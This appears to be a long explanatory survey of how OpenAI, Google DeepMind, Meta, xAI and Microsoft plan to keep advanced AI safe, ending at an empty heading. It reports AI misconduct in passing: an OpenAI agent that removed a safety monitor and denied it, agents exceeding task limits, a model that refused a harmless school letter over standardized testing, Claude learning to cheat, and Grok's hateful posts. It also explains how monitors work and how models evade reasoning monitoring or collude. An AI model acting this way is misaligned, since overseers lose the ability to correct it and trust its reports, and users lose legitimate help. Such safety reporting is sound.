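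*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports that the team never received anything close to 20%, according to half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for extra chips. The team published an experiment in which a weaker model controlled a stronger one, but the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas. Five sources said access got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with the board to fire Altman and a staff revolt brought Altman back. Another said the shortage had existed from the start. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike's public account agrees with theirs.

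Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups. Leike wrote that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". He wanted the company to put far more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit*.

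Altman and Brockman thanked Leike and agreed that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They said they would accept delays to releases to meet safety requirements. They also favoured rigorous testing of models under development over theoretical work on the safety of much later ones. In a separate statement, OpenAI said that safety work had always happened across the company and that its investment would only increase.

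OpenAI spread the team's work across the company, and an Alignment team and a Safety Systems team now do part of it. This may bring safety researchers closer to the models that customers use, but OpenAI has no public target like the 20% that outsiders could use to check how much it devotes to the work. Less than a year before the original deadline, Pachocki wrote in his essay that much more progress was needed.

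### The current research agenda

Pachocki divides alignment into goal alignment and value alignment. If a firm asks an agent to cut its computing costs, goal alignment is whether the agent really tries to cut them, and value alignment is whether it leaves the backups alone even though nobody told it to. Pachocki considers value alignment more important in the long run because capable models will increasingly face situations that their instructions and training did not cover. They must also keep human values whether or not they believe people are watching.

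He describes two current methods, each with a known weakness. In the first, another AI usually checks a model's actions against written principles and rewards the model for following them. This works well in ordinary cases but can fail in situations that training did not cover. The agents in the Hugging Face incident followed a rule against manipulating people but went beyond the limits of their task.

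In the second method, developers train a model on examples of good character, or strengthen the parts of its early training that reflect such character. If they train it hard enough on very difficult goals, the model can learn to use good-sounding reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal. Pachocki says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but he warns that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence.

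Because neither method is reliable, OpenAI also needs to detect when they fail. It mainly does this by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning, so that training doesn't directly encourage the model to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says this monitoring is becoming less reliable, partly because models can now do more without writing out their reasoning and are getting better at manipulating it. OpenAI is looking for ways to restore the method's reliability and to combine it with monitors that examine a model's internal activity.

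The automated researcher is still central to the plan. In June, Altman and Pachocki thought AI might be doing a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-August the number of experiments per researcher had reached its highest level since the company began counting in January 2025. People still chose the research priorities and decided whether to pause or release a system. When agents succeeded at tasks that took them between four and eight hours, a person had intervened at least once in more than half of the cases.

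Pachocki admits this plan could speed up the development he fears. He does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right choice for the field, but he sees no other way for OpenAI to stay at the frontier, so the company focuses on recursive self-improvement. He argues that safety has usually advanced together with capability. For example, learning from human feedback made early assistants possible, and monitoring models' written reasoning came from the work that taught them to reason.

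Pachocki also says that current algorithms make the most progress on abilities that are easy to measure, which supports a warning in Anthropic's study of automated researchers that capability may improve faster than alignment. He proposes tying further scaling to confidence in safety. He wants auditors, governments or international bodies to enforce common safety standards, and says that OpenAI will hold back on its own if necessary.

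### The Model Spec

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that every instruction has a level of authority. Nobody can override the hard rules, such as the ban on helping a user build a bomb. Most of the other rules are defaults that users and developers can change, so GPT will usually insult a user who asks for it in fun.

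OpenAI does not want its models to pursue humanity's benefit on their own initiative, a position that reflects its fear of concentrated power. If models chose which instructions to obey based on what was good for society, OpenAI would be deciding moral questions for everybody, because it trains them. OpenAI still writes the hard rules, so it keeps some of that power.

The version published in October 2025 began with three goals for the company: to release models that empower people, to prevent serious harm, and to protect what OpenAI (2025) called its "license to operate" from legal and reputational damage. A year later the company reorganised the document around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives the reason: models that act in the world need good judgement where their instructions run out. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around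 Five Core Values* (2026) summarises the values:

- Faithfulness to human intent, the foundation of the others, means understanding what people want and helping them pursue it.
- Harm minimization means respecting firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is unsure.
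- Human agency means leaving people better able to make sense of their situation and decide what to do about it.
- Care means considering everyone the work affects, respecting social and professional norms, and producing work that people can trust.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that, under the new Spec, GPT should support human attempts to correct it or shut it down and should report signs that it is misaligned. GPT may warn a user who is about to send an angry email that they could regret it, but the user decides whether to send it. Mowshowitz welcomes the section on correction and considers the document solid, though he thinks many of its new examples are too easy to guide a model through hard cases.

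Mowshowitz also finds the Spec even further from Anthropic's constitution than before, because it still relies on principles and rules of action, while Anthropic emphasises character. Pachocki wrote in September that an aligned AI should act with love for humanity. The previous Spec had a section on that idea, but the October version gives it less emphasis, and Mowshowitz considers this a mistake.

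OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully follow the Spec. The week before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026).

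## Google DeepMind's view: prepare for AGI through technical research and public debate

Google DeepMind has published a detailed technical plan for keeping AI from causing a catastrophe. Its safety researchers expect AI to improve in fairly small steps, so they want safety methods they can test on each new model and quickly add to how developers already build AI. They also say technical work is only half of what is needed, and the company's leaders have opened an institute to encourage public debate about AGI.

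Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) set out the plan in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Rohin Shah leads the AGI Safety and Alignment Team, the company's main group working directly on existential risk. In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, Shah and Farquhar (2026) still recommend the 2025 paper as the best account of the team's overall vision, though the team now concentrates more on getting safety work into products.

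### Four sources of severe harm

Shah and colleagues address "severe harm", meaning incidents big enough to significantly harm humanity. Extinction clearly counts and a self-driving car crash does not. They leave it to society to draw the line in between. They sort the risks mainly by who, if anyone, intends the harm, because that largely determines which defences work:

- **Misuse:** for example, a hacker uses an AI system to attack a power station.
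- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly does harm that its developer did not intend. It might give a wrong answer that it knows will survive checking.
- **Mistakes:** the AI system does harm without realising it. An agent running a power grid might overload a line because it does not know the line needs maintenance.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the way many people, organisations or AI systems interact, and correcting any one of them would not have prevented it. For instance, several developers might each cut their testing short because the others had.

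The plan concentrates on misuse and misalignment, which both involve an adversary. Shah and colleagues think ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual release, can make severe accidents very unlikely when nobody is trying to defeat the safeguards. They leave out structural risks because addressing them often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer can't create alone.

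To prevent misuse, the company tests models for dangerous abilities under its Frontier Safety Framework and adds safeguards if it finds any. It can train the model to refuse harmful requests, monitor how people use it, limit risky abilities to approved users and protect the model from theft. Removing a dangerous ability altogether would be better, but in 2025 researchers had no reliable way to do it. Testers then try to break the safeguards, and they may be told exactly how the safeguards work to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

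### Two lines of defence against misalignment

The first line of defence is to train a model to have the right aims. This is difficult because people can't usefully judge work that is beyond them, a problem OpenAI's Superalignment team also faced. For example, a casual Go player can't tell whether a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion program, is brilliant or a blunder.

Shah and colleagues propose "amplified oversight", in which AI helps people judge AI. Two copies of a model might point out flaws in each other's work to a human judge. If one copy hid a weakness in a piece of software, the other would gain by exposing it, and the judge could then mark the first copy down. The aim is feedback as good as a person would give if they understood all the model's reasons and had unlimited time to think. The method depends on people judging well once the AI has simplified the questions, and even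 then they may be consistently biased.

Good feedback on training tasks also doesn't guarantee good behaviour on new ones, so researchers search for situations where the model fails and add them to its training.

The second line of defence is for cases where all this has failed. The company would treat the model like an employee who might be a spy, giving it access only to the files and tools its task requires. A monitoring system that uses little computing power would check everything the model did and pass suspicious cases to a more capable system that uses more. The company might also keep the monitor's verdicts out of training, for the same reason that OpenAI tries not to reward or punish its models' written reasoning.

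Both lines of defense rely on AI to supervise AI, so they could fail together. A misaligned monitor might collude with a misaligned model by not reporting it. Shah and colleagues say that any supervision-based argument for a model's safety has to hold up against such collusion.

In 2025, Google DeepMind researchers wrote that the simplest argument for a model's safety was that it couldn't do severe harm even if it tried, but they warned that this might soon stop being true. A developer would then have to show that it would catch harmful behavior in time, that training had given the model the right aims, or that researchers understood the model's workings well enough to certify it. The DeepMind researchers considered the last option a long way off.

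Shah and colleagues consider their plan closest to Anthropic's, though theirs puts more emphasis on monitoring, security and training for unfamiliar situations. They differ more from OpenAI, whose Superalignment team made building an automated safety researcher its main goal. Google DeepMind's researchers would also automate safety work where they could, but only to speed it up.

### The bet on gradual progress

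Shah and colleagues found it plausible that developers would build powerful AI by 2030. They saw no fundamental barrier that would stop AI from surpassing human ability, and thought it could start speeding up its own development in a runaway loop. They nevertheless based their plan on the assumption that AI's general ability won't jump suddenly when computing power and research effort grow gradually.

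That assumption concerns the size of each step, not how quickly the steps come. If AI research accelerated, several generations of models could arrive within months. The company could still test its methods on each generation, but it would have much less time to fix any problems it found. Because the plan relies on this assumption, it covers only the next several increases in scale. It considers systems as good as the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, and leaves the new risks of superintelligence to later work.

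Shah is also less pessimistic than many of his colleagues in AI safety. In a 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin on the 80,000 Hours podcast, he said there was "no particularly compelling argument" that AI systems would by default end up with goals catastrophically different from humanity's. He stressed that his opinions were his alone.

If he is right, developers have a good chance of finding and fixing faults as they go. But MIRI's objection to OpenAI's gradual releases applies here too, because a small increase in ability can still bring a large change in behaviour. A model only slightly more capable than its predecessor might be the first that could evade its monitors.

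### From AGI to superintelligence

Genewein and colleagues discuss superintelligence, which the safety plan leaves for later. As they describe it, a superintelligence would outperform tens of thousands of experts and work perhaps ten times faster. The experts in this comparison may use only the technology of 2010, because otherwise they could pass any test by building a superintelligence and asking it for the answer. Narrow systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, don't qualify, however good they are. A single superintelligence could consist of millions of copies of an AI system working together.

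This threshold is based on a theoretical measure of intelligence that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, developed with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. It averages a system's performance over every task that a computer could in principle set, giving simpler tasks more weight. The measure is a continuous scale, and human ability has no special place on it. Genewein and colleagues think AI is unlikely to stop near the human level.

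Google DeepMind researchers describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which developers could follow at the same time. The first is to keep scaling, with larger models, more data and more computing power. The second is to find a new method that overcomes the limits of current methods. The third is that large groups of AI agents might become superintelligent together, much as a company can do things that none of its employees could do alone. The fourth is recursive self-improvement.

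Recursive self-improvement could change how AI ability grows. In exponential growth, a quantity x grows at a rate proportional to itself, dx/dt = kx, and every doubling takes the same time. If greater ability also raises the percentage growth rate, growth can become hyperbolic. In the simple case dx/dt = kx², each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and x would become infinite in a finite time.

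Several obstacles could slow AI long before that:

- Good training data could run out, though models might learn from experience that they generate themselves.
- Each further advance may take more research and computing power than the last.
- Today's methods may reach their natural limits by the end of the decade.
- AI may not form concepts as useful as those people develop. One theory is that people need such concepts because they can exchange so little information at a time, a limit that computers don't share.

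Genewein and colleagues leave open how much each obstacle would matter. Even without further breakthroughs, they expect today's abilities to become very cheap. If the computing cost of a task falls by three quarters each year, a job that costs $1 billion now would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Their examples of expensive work that could become widely affordable include finding nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux operating system. If costs do fall this way, restricting a dangerous ability to approved users would give society only limited time to prepare, because other developers could soon offer the same ability cheaply.

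The 2025 plan omits some of the risk from large groups of interacting agents, one of the four routes that the company's own researchers describe, because that risk is partly structural. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) presents the period after AGI as a subject for experiments and governance instead of philosophical speculation.

### An institute for debate

That essay appeared on the website of the DeepMind Institute, which Google and Google DeepMind researchers launched on 16 September 2026. Legg is the institute's managing editor and directs it with Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, who oversees research at Google. Hassabis is now Google DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Google's parent company, Alphabet, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

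The institute publishes essays by researchers inside and outside the company and aims to make academic work accessible to the public (Curi, 2026, *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*). One of the first essays evaluates eleven policies for dealing with economic disruption from AI. According to a notice on the DeepMind Institute home page, the essays should not be treated as Google's official view. The company's senior researchers can therefore argue for strict rules there without committing Google to follow them.

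### The dispute over readable reasoning

Shah and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, wrote one of the launch essays, *The case for reasoning transparency*. It is about the "chain of thought", the written reasoning that OpenAI also monitors. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) compares the chain of thought to a scratchpad. A model can do only so much reasoning in one step, so it writes down an intermediate result and reads it back before continuing.

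In the July 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about forty researchers, including some from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, called this an imperfect but promising way to monitor AI. They warned that it might be fragile and asked developers to consider how their design decisions would affect it. Jakub Pachocki, now on the other side of the dispute, co-wrote the paper, as The Next Web (2026) pointed out.

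The argument broke out on 1 September 2026, when The Information reported that OpenAI had given GPT-6 Astra a new design that could make its reasoning harder to monitor. Fortune (2026) identified the technique as a looped Transformer. An ordinary Transformer, the standard design for language models, passes each piece of text through a fixed series of layers, so it has to write out long reasoning in the scratchpad. A looped Transformer repeats some of its layers, so it can do more reasoning before it writes anything. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date". Several experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying the design and extending it until nobody could follow a model's reasoning.

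Google DeepMind researchers Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) had already devised a way to measure how much hidden reasoning a model could do, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. They define "opaque serial depth" as the length of the longest computation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps. If a model with 100 layers ran through them four times before writing a word, its hidden chain of computation would be roughly four times as long as with a single pass. The measure gives an upper limit on hidden reasoning, but can't show whether a model does any, or what that reasoning is about.

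Shah and Dragan say developers can keep this view of a model's reasoning. According to Syzov's report for the Ukrainian site InternetUA (2026), they propose either limiting opaque serial depth or requiring developers to prove that less transparent models are just as easy to monitor. A limit would be easier to check but might rule out some efficient and harmless designs. Requiring proof would give developers more freedom but would depend on tests, and models can increasingly detect when they are being tested.

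Pachocki had answered the early reports two weeks before the essay appeared, writing that he wanted "to prevent a race into unmonitorability kicked off by confused reporting". OpenAI admitted that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers had the model try to evade monitoring. Pachocki, quoted in The Deep View, explained that this was "largely just a general consequence of increasing intelligence", since a smarter model can solve easy problems without writing down every step. He said OpenAI was working on making its models write out more of their reasoning.

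If models become opaque because of their design, developers can choose a different one, but if the cause is greater intelligence, a limit on design would only delay the problem and developers would need other ways to monitor models. The Stack reports that Astra became more opaque as it got better at doing tasks without first putting them into words, which either cause, or both, could explain. In December, the AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reported that several of the properties that let people monitor AI were weakening, based on tests that the institute, a British government body, ran on models before release. A general decline gives Pachocki's explanation some support, but it also makes Shah and Dragan's proposals more urgent.

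Redwood Research wants companies to report opaque serial depth regularly and let outsiders verify the figures. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also prefers designs that have to reason in readable text, but only "all else equal". A company that finds a more capable design without that constraint will rarely think all else is equal, and if it adopts the design, its rivals will have a reason to do the same.

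### Legg and Hassabis on timelines, risk and regulation

In their launch essay, Legg, Hassabis and Manyika wrote that today's AI still fails at some basic tasks, but that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived. His answer depends on the definition, and he is an author of three documents that use different ones. The launch essay requires all the cognitive abilities of the human brain, the 2025 plan considers a level matching the top 1% of skilled adults, and Genewein and colleagues require only median ability on most cognitive tasks. A system could therefore meet the last definition but not the other two.

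He and Hassabis describe the dangers in similar terms. Their essay names cyberattacks and biological threats as current concerns, and loss of control as a possible danger from future systems that improve themselves. Hassabis has also spoken of a "non-zero" probability of disaster, as the French site Developpez.com reported in *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* (2026). That is much less informative than Amodei's 25%, because it could mean any probability above zero.

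Hassabis has been more specific about what governments should do. In an essay first posted on X, he proposed an American-led body to test the most capable models. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, passing them could become a condition of release in the United States. The body would eventually keep some tests secret so that companies couldn't prepare their models for them. If the situation became serious enough, the scheme could extend to a coordinated slowdown. Legg has been more tentative about slowing down. He said that AI's capabilities must not outpace safety controls, but described Amodei's proposal to slow releases only as "worth considering".

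Hassabis calls this a critical moment for safety, yet he would begin without binding rules. The 2025 plan by Shah and colleagues offers a way to reconcile these positions. They warn that premature regulation can backfire, noting that deregulating airlines brought large economic benefits without making flying less safe. For most risks, they would release a technology in stages and tighten safeguards as problems appear. They make an exception for severe harm, because safeguards added after a catastrophe would come too late. Scientists on the Manhattan Project, for example, had to rule out in advance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

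Urgent safeguards and gradual regulation are therefore compatible if the voluntary period ends before models can do severe harm. Hassabis would wait until the tests are shown to work before making them mandatory, but models could become dangerous before then, particularly if he is right that AGI is close. While the tests are voluntary, a reckless developer could decline to take part. An American requirement could also keep a model off the American market without stopping its developer from releasing it elsewhere. Manyika told Axios that he didn't know how safety could work "on a country-by-country basis".

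### Why technical work inside one company is not enough

Shah and colleagues call governance "equally if not more important" than their own research, which they don't claim could make AI safe by itself. If Google DeepMind blocked help with biological weapons and a rival did not, a terrorist would use the rival's model. Similarly, if one company kept its models' reasoning readable, its competitors' models would not become easier to monitor.

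Commercial products also complicate the research. A safety team inside Google can put its methods into models that a very large number of people use, which an outside laboratory can't do. But Shah told Wiblin that the company has to produce a single model that satisfies perhaps a hundred requirements. A change that makes the model safer can unexpectedly make it worse at something else. So a safety method that works in an experiment may still need much more work, and the agreement of other teams, before it reaches the public.

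## Meta, xAI and Microsoft: three other accounts of safe superintelligence

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind expect that keeping a superintelligence under control will require difficult research. The leaders of Meta, xAI and Microsoft put more weight on a single choice about what to build or who should have it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta wants to give superintelligence to everyone, so that no person, company or machine can dominate the rest. Elon Musk wants xAI to build an AI so curious that it would choose to keep humanity alive. Mustafa Suleyman wants Microsoft to build systems that surpass people in particular fields and have little freedom to act alone.

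### Meta: superintelligence for everyone

Zuckerberg announced his plan on 30 July 2025 in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short public letter. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems improve themselves, though slowly, and that superintelligence was in sight. A personal superintelligence, as he described it, would know its user well and work towards that user's goals. He contrasted this with the plans of others in the industry who, he claimed, want to direct superintelligence centrally and automate all valuable work. He wrote briefly about the dangers, saying that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns", which he did not describe, and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source".

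Zuckerberg gave the full argument a year later, in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone* (August 2026). He argues that because people's values conflict, a single superintelligence would have to favour some people's values over others' and could not be benevolent to everyone. He therefore thinks safety must come from a balance of power, in which many AI systems with different owners check one another, much as competing businesses and branches of government do. For example, a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win cases they deserved to lose, but he expects courts would be fairer than they are today if everyone had one.

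Zuckerberg thinks the most dangerous course would be for leading developers to train powerful models and keep them to themselves, even for responsible reasons. He is "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks that others discuss, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). OpenAI's Sam Altman also favours wide access, but accepts that he may sometimes have to limit it for safety. Zuckerberg is warier of limits because he thinks they lead towards centralization.

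### Where the balance could fail

The lawyer example works because both sides in court have the same tools and a judge decides between them. But a million well-meaning people with AI virologists would not cancel out one person who used theirs to release a plague. Zuckerberg replies that defenders will have more computing power than attackers. He also wants governments to control dangerous materials and approve new treatments faster.

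He adds that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused serious trouble, so he would change course if harmful examples began to appear. Dario Amodei argues that such attacks have been rare because few people have both the skill and the desire to kill at random. If he is right, AI could make such people more common. The first harmful example might also be a catastrophe, which is why Google DeepMind's safety researchers would not wait for one.

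Zuckerberg's account of alignment has a similar weakness. He wants an agent to share its user's goals instead of its developer's, within legal and safety limits. As a example of the problem he wants to avoid, he cites a model that refused to help with a letter to a school's prospective parents because it considered standardized testing unethical. He reasons that people won't adopt agents they can't trust, so if billions of people are using and scrutinizing them, developers will have solved alignment. But a misaligned model could also seem trustworthy in everyday use, so wide adoption wouldn't prove that it was aligned. Billions of agents running on the same model would also share its faults, so they would be poor checks on one another. Zuckerberg partly anticipates this problem, since he thinks having several frontier developers with different values would strengthen the balance.

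He is most candid about recursive self-improvement. He thinks a developer that did not let its AI improve itself would fall behind, but that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence from the same electricity and might then outweigh everyone else combined. He proposes that companies such as Meta build so much computing power that they can spare some for self-improvement while people direct most of it.

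That remedy is fragile because a system with much less computing power can still dominate if it uses that power more efficiently. If people direct 90% of the world's computing power and a self-improving system uses the other 10% 100 times as efficiently, people have 90 units of effective computing power and the system has 1,000, or about 92% of the total. The balance survives only if everyone else quickly gets the same improvements. Zuckerberg also wants developers to watch such a system's objectives closely and to coordinate if they see signs of harm, though he doesn't consider an AI that sets its own goals inherently harmful.

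Some critics share Zuckerberg's aim but doubt that Meta's plan would achieve it. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has long argued for decentralized AI, objects that balancing power among a system's users does not give them control over the system. As Shimabukuro (2026) summarizes his objection, every personal superintelligence could still run on Meta's computers and under Meta's licences. PPC Land notes that Zuckerberg compares a world where one person has superintelligence with a world where everyone does, but does not consider one where everyone has some and a few have far more. Meta could itself create that inequality, because it plans to auction extra computing power to paying users.

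### Which models Meta opens

Open release would address part of Goertzel's objection. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can run the model on their own machines. They can also retrain it to remove its safeguards, and the company cannot recall it.

The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* recounts that Meta published its Llama models from 2023 onwards, then turned to proprietary models that it could charge for. Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, read the July 2025 letter as a sign that Meta was retreating from publishing its models. Meta released the first of the proprietary models, Muse Spark, in April 2026.

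In August, Zuckerberg partly reversed course. Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a personal computer, under a permissive licence (Chan, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, 2026). In September it launched Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would release the weights (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). On 12 October it offered its most capable models through its own service (Meta, *Muse Wonder*, 2026). Three days later it published the weights of Muse Spark Open, a large but less capable model (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). That model has 816 billion parameters and can run on two high-end desktop computers.

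Meta now releases the weights of some strong models but not those of its best. It gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because the weights would be public, and said the model met Meta's thresholds for release. But Meta encourages developers to train the model further, and anyone who can do that can try to undo the safety training. Meta published the weights before the full evaluation report came out, so if the report revealed a serious problem, Meta could not withdraw copies that people had already downloaded.

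Meta's safety staff take a broader view of the dangers than Zuckerberg's emphasis on centralization might suggest. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta also announced a safety report on Muse Spark and research on how its models reason about safety in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute welcomed Meta's new engagement with these risks and praised its analysis of how serious harm could happen. But they judged its provisions on loss of control "entirely inadequate", and said the same of the best efforts of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

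### xAI: an AI that wants to understand the universe

Musk warned about AI years before he founded xAI. In 2017 he wrote that it posed "vastly more risk than North Korea", and he later called for a pause in development. When xAI launched in July 2023, its website named Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, as an adviser, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune (2023) also reported that month that Musk considered AGI inevitable and wanted to influence it, which he could not do as a spectator.

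In March 2024 Elon Musk told the Abundance Summit, a technology conference, that AI had perhaps a 10% or 20% chance of ending humanity. In September 2026 he called the danger "very significant at this point", according to *Is AI safety a smokescreen?* (Legum, 2026).

Musk's plan for avoiding that outcome is to make AI "maximally curious" and "maximally truth-seeking". He argues that an AI that wanted to understand the universe would prefer a universe with humanity in it, because humanity makes it more interesting. In the same way, he says, Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He calls this his best idea for AI safety. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* quotes the argument at length and then disputes it.

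Musk prefers this to programming morality into an AI because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and because he fears that a model taught to be good could flip into its opposite. This problem is known as the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of Nintendo's hero Luigi. According to Samaa TV, Musk also says developers must never teach an AI to lie, which he calls a path to a dystopian future.

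Parts of this are sensible. People could supervise an honest AI much more easily, because it would admit to having switched off a safety monitor. In an Anthropic experiment, Claude learned to cheat and then behaved destructively in other ways, which suggests that a model's character can turn bad quite broadly. But the same worry applies to Musk's plan, because a model that learns to tell the truth also learns what a lie is.

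### Why would curiosity imply care?

The online post *maximal curiousity is not useful* distinguishes two reasons an AI might value truth. It might want knowledge because knowledge helps it achieve another goal. What happens to people would then depend on that goal, and curiosity would not protect them. Or it might value knowledge for its own sake, like a child who loves dinosaurs. Musk's argument requires the second kind of AI.

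Even such an AI might not care about people. Biologists find mice fascinating and still dissect them. A curious superintelligence might learn more from painful experiments on people, or from watching them fight wars, than from leaving them in peace. Or it might keep a few thousand of us and use the rest of the planet for something else.

Musk compares Earth with a lifeless planet, but a superintelligence could also use Earth's matter and energy to build enormous telescopes, or computers that simulate millions of civilizations. Humanity would be safe only if it remained the most interesting possible use of Earth, even after the AI had learned most of what people could teach it.

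One could repair the argument by having the AI value human flourishing as well as truth. People's safety would then depend on the AI's care for them rather than its curiosity, and xAI would have to decide what flourishing means, which brings back the question of whose morality to use. Developers would also need a reliable way to instil the right kind of curiosity. Training can produce an aim that only resembles the intended one, as with the agent that learned to go where the coin used to be.

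### xAI's safety work

Musk's estimate would justify a large safety effort, but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI, or of continuing work on existential safety. They considered evidence up to early June 2026, and xAI did not answer the institute's survey, so they may have missed private work. xAI's published test results include no data on how well its models can do AI research, the ability needed for recursive self-improvement. The company has a safety framework, but the reviewers found no procedure linking a dangerous test result to a release decision.

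An incident in July 2025 showed that a general commitment to truth determines little about a model's behaviour. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok attacked Jews and repeatedly called itself "MechaHitler" on X, Musk's social network. xAI deleted posts and said it had acted to ban hate speech, thereby imposing the kind of moral rule that Musk had hoped curiosity would make unnecessary.

A former xAI engineer who now heads an AI safety think tank has since sued the company, alleging that it fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).

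xAI could test part of Musk's theory. It could train two otherwise identical models, reward one of them more strongly for seeking the truth, and compare how they treat people in situations that neither has met before. A good result would not prove that a superintelligence would spare humanity, but it would be better evidence than an analogy with Mars.

### Microsoft: superintelligence within limits

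In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Suleyman (2025) distinguishes containing an AI (securing and controlling it) from aligning it (making it care enough about people not to harm them). He argues that a superintelligence that kept improving would have to be both contained and aligned permanently, and that every company and government would have to succeed at this. He writes that no developer, safety researcher or policy expert he had met could explain how to guarantee it.

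Suleyman instead proposes building humanist superintelligence, meaning systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one field, with real restrictions on their autonomy. A medical system could diagnose rare diseases better than any doctor without being able to run a company or redesign itself. In *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* (Suleyman, 2025), a version for Project Syndicate, he wrote that AI must remain "unequivocally subordinate to humanity".

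Suleyman's main example is MAI-DxO, Microsoft's diagnostic system. The New England Journal of Medicine regularly publishes difficult cases for doctors to solve. He reports that MAI-DxO diagnosed 85% of them correctly, while human doctors reached about 20% at most and ordered more expensive tests.

The example also shows why the limits may be hard to keep. Doctors would use MAI-DxO for a narrow purpose, but it coordinates general-purpose language models, so its underlying abilities are broad. Another of Suleyman's three applications, an AI companion that helps everyone learn, work and cope with daily life, covers more than one field. Under Google DeepMind's definition, a truly narrow system would not be a superintelligence. Narrowness also does more to prevent loss of control than to prevent misuse, because a system confined to biology could still help somebody design a pathogen.

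Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge* (Albergotti, 2025). Suleyman said that accelerating at all costs would be "a crazy suicide mission". Open Magazine's *Inside the Rise of Mustafa Suleyman, the Man Steering Microsoft’s AI Conscience* reports that he has promised to stop if the company's systems endanger humanity. His essay says only that Microsoft won't build superintelligence "at any cost, with no limits". It doesn't specify a test result that would make the company stop, or anyone other than management who would make that decision.

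### What Microsoft has done since

*Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Suleyman said in September 2026 it was time for the leading developers to coordinate on safety, which would include telling third parties how capable their models are. Disclosing this would be a practical step, because outsiders cannot judge whether a system has stayed within its limits unless they know what it can do.

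The same week, Suleyman said that AI systems are not conscious and that the way Anthropic trains Claude could make AI impossible to control (Constantin, *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude*, 2026). He also warned that AI could become a "silicon species" that rivals humans (Euronews, *AI could create a 'silicon species' that rivals humans, Microsoft chief warns*, 2026). Suleyman wants AI to be a subordinate tool. Anthropic encourages Claude to see itself as an ethical person, which might make it less willing to accept that role. Neither Microsoft nor Anthropic has shown that its approach would work on a superintelligence.

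Microsoft also publishes an online magazine, *The Humanist Review of AI*. *On the Eve of Abundance* (2026), which the magazine released in November, is a discussion between Suleyman and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Essays and interviews explain the idea, but they can't show whether Microsoft's models have the promised limits. The Future of Life Institute's index does not cover Microsoft, so there is no assessment of its safety research comparable with those of Meta and xAI.

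Suleyman told Bloomberg (2025) that Microsoft had earned its customers' trust over fifty years by being careful. But the company's commercial interests extend well beyond his vision. Its cloud service is one of the places where developers can download Muse Spark Open, a general-purpose model that users can retrain as they like.

### Openness, autonomy and control

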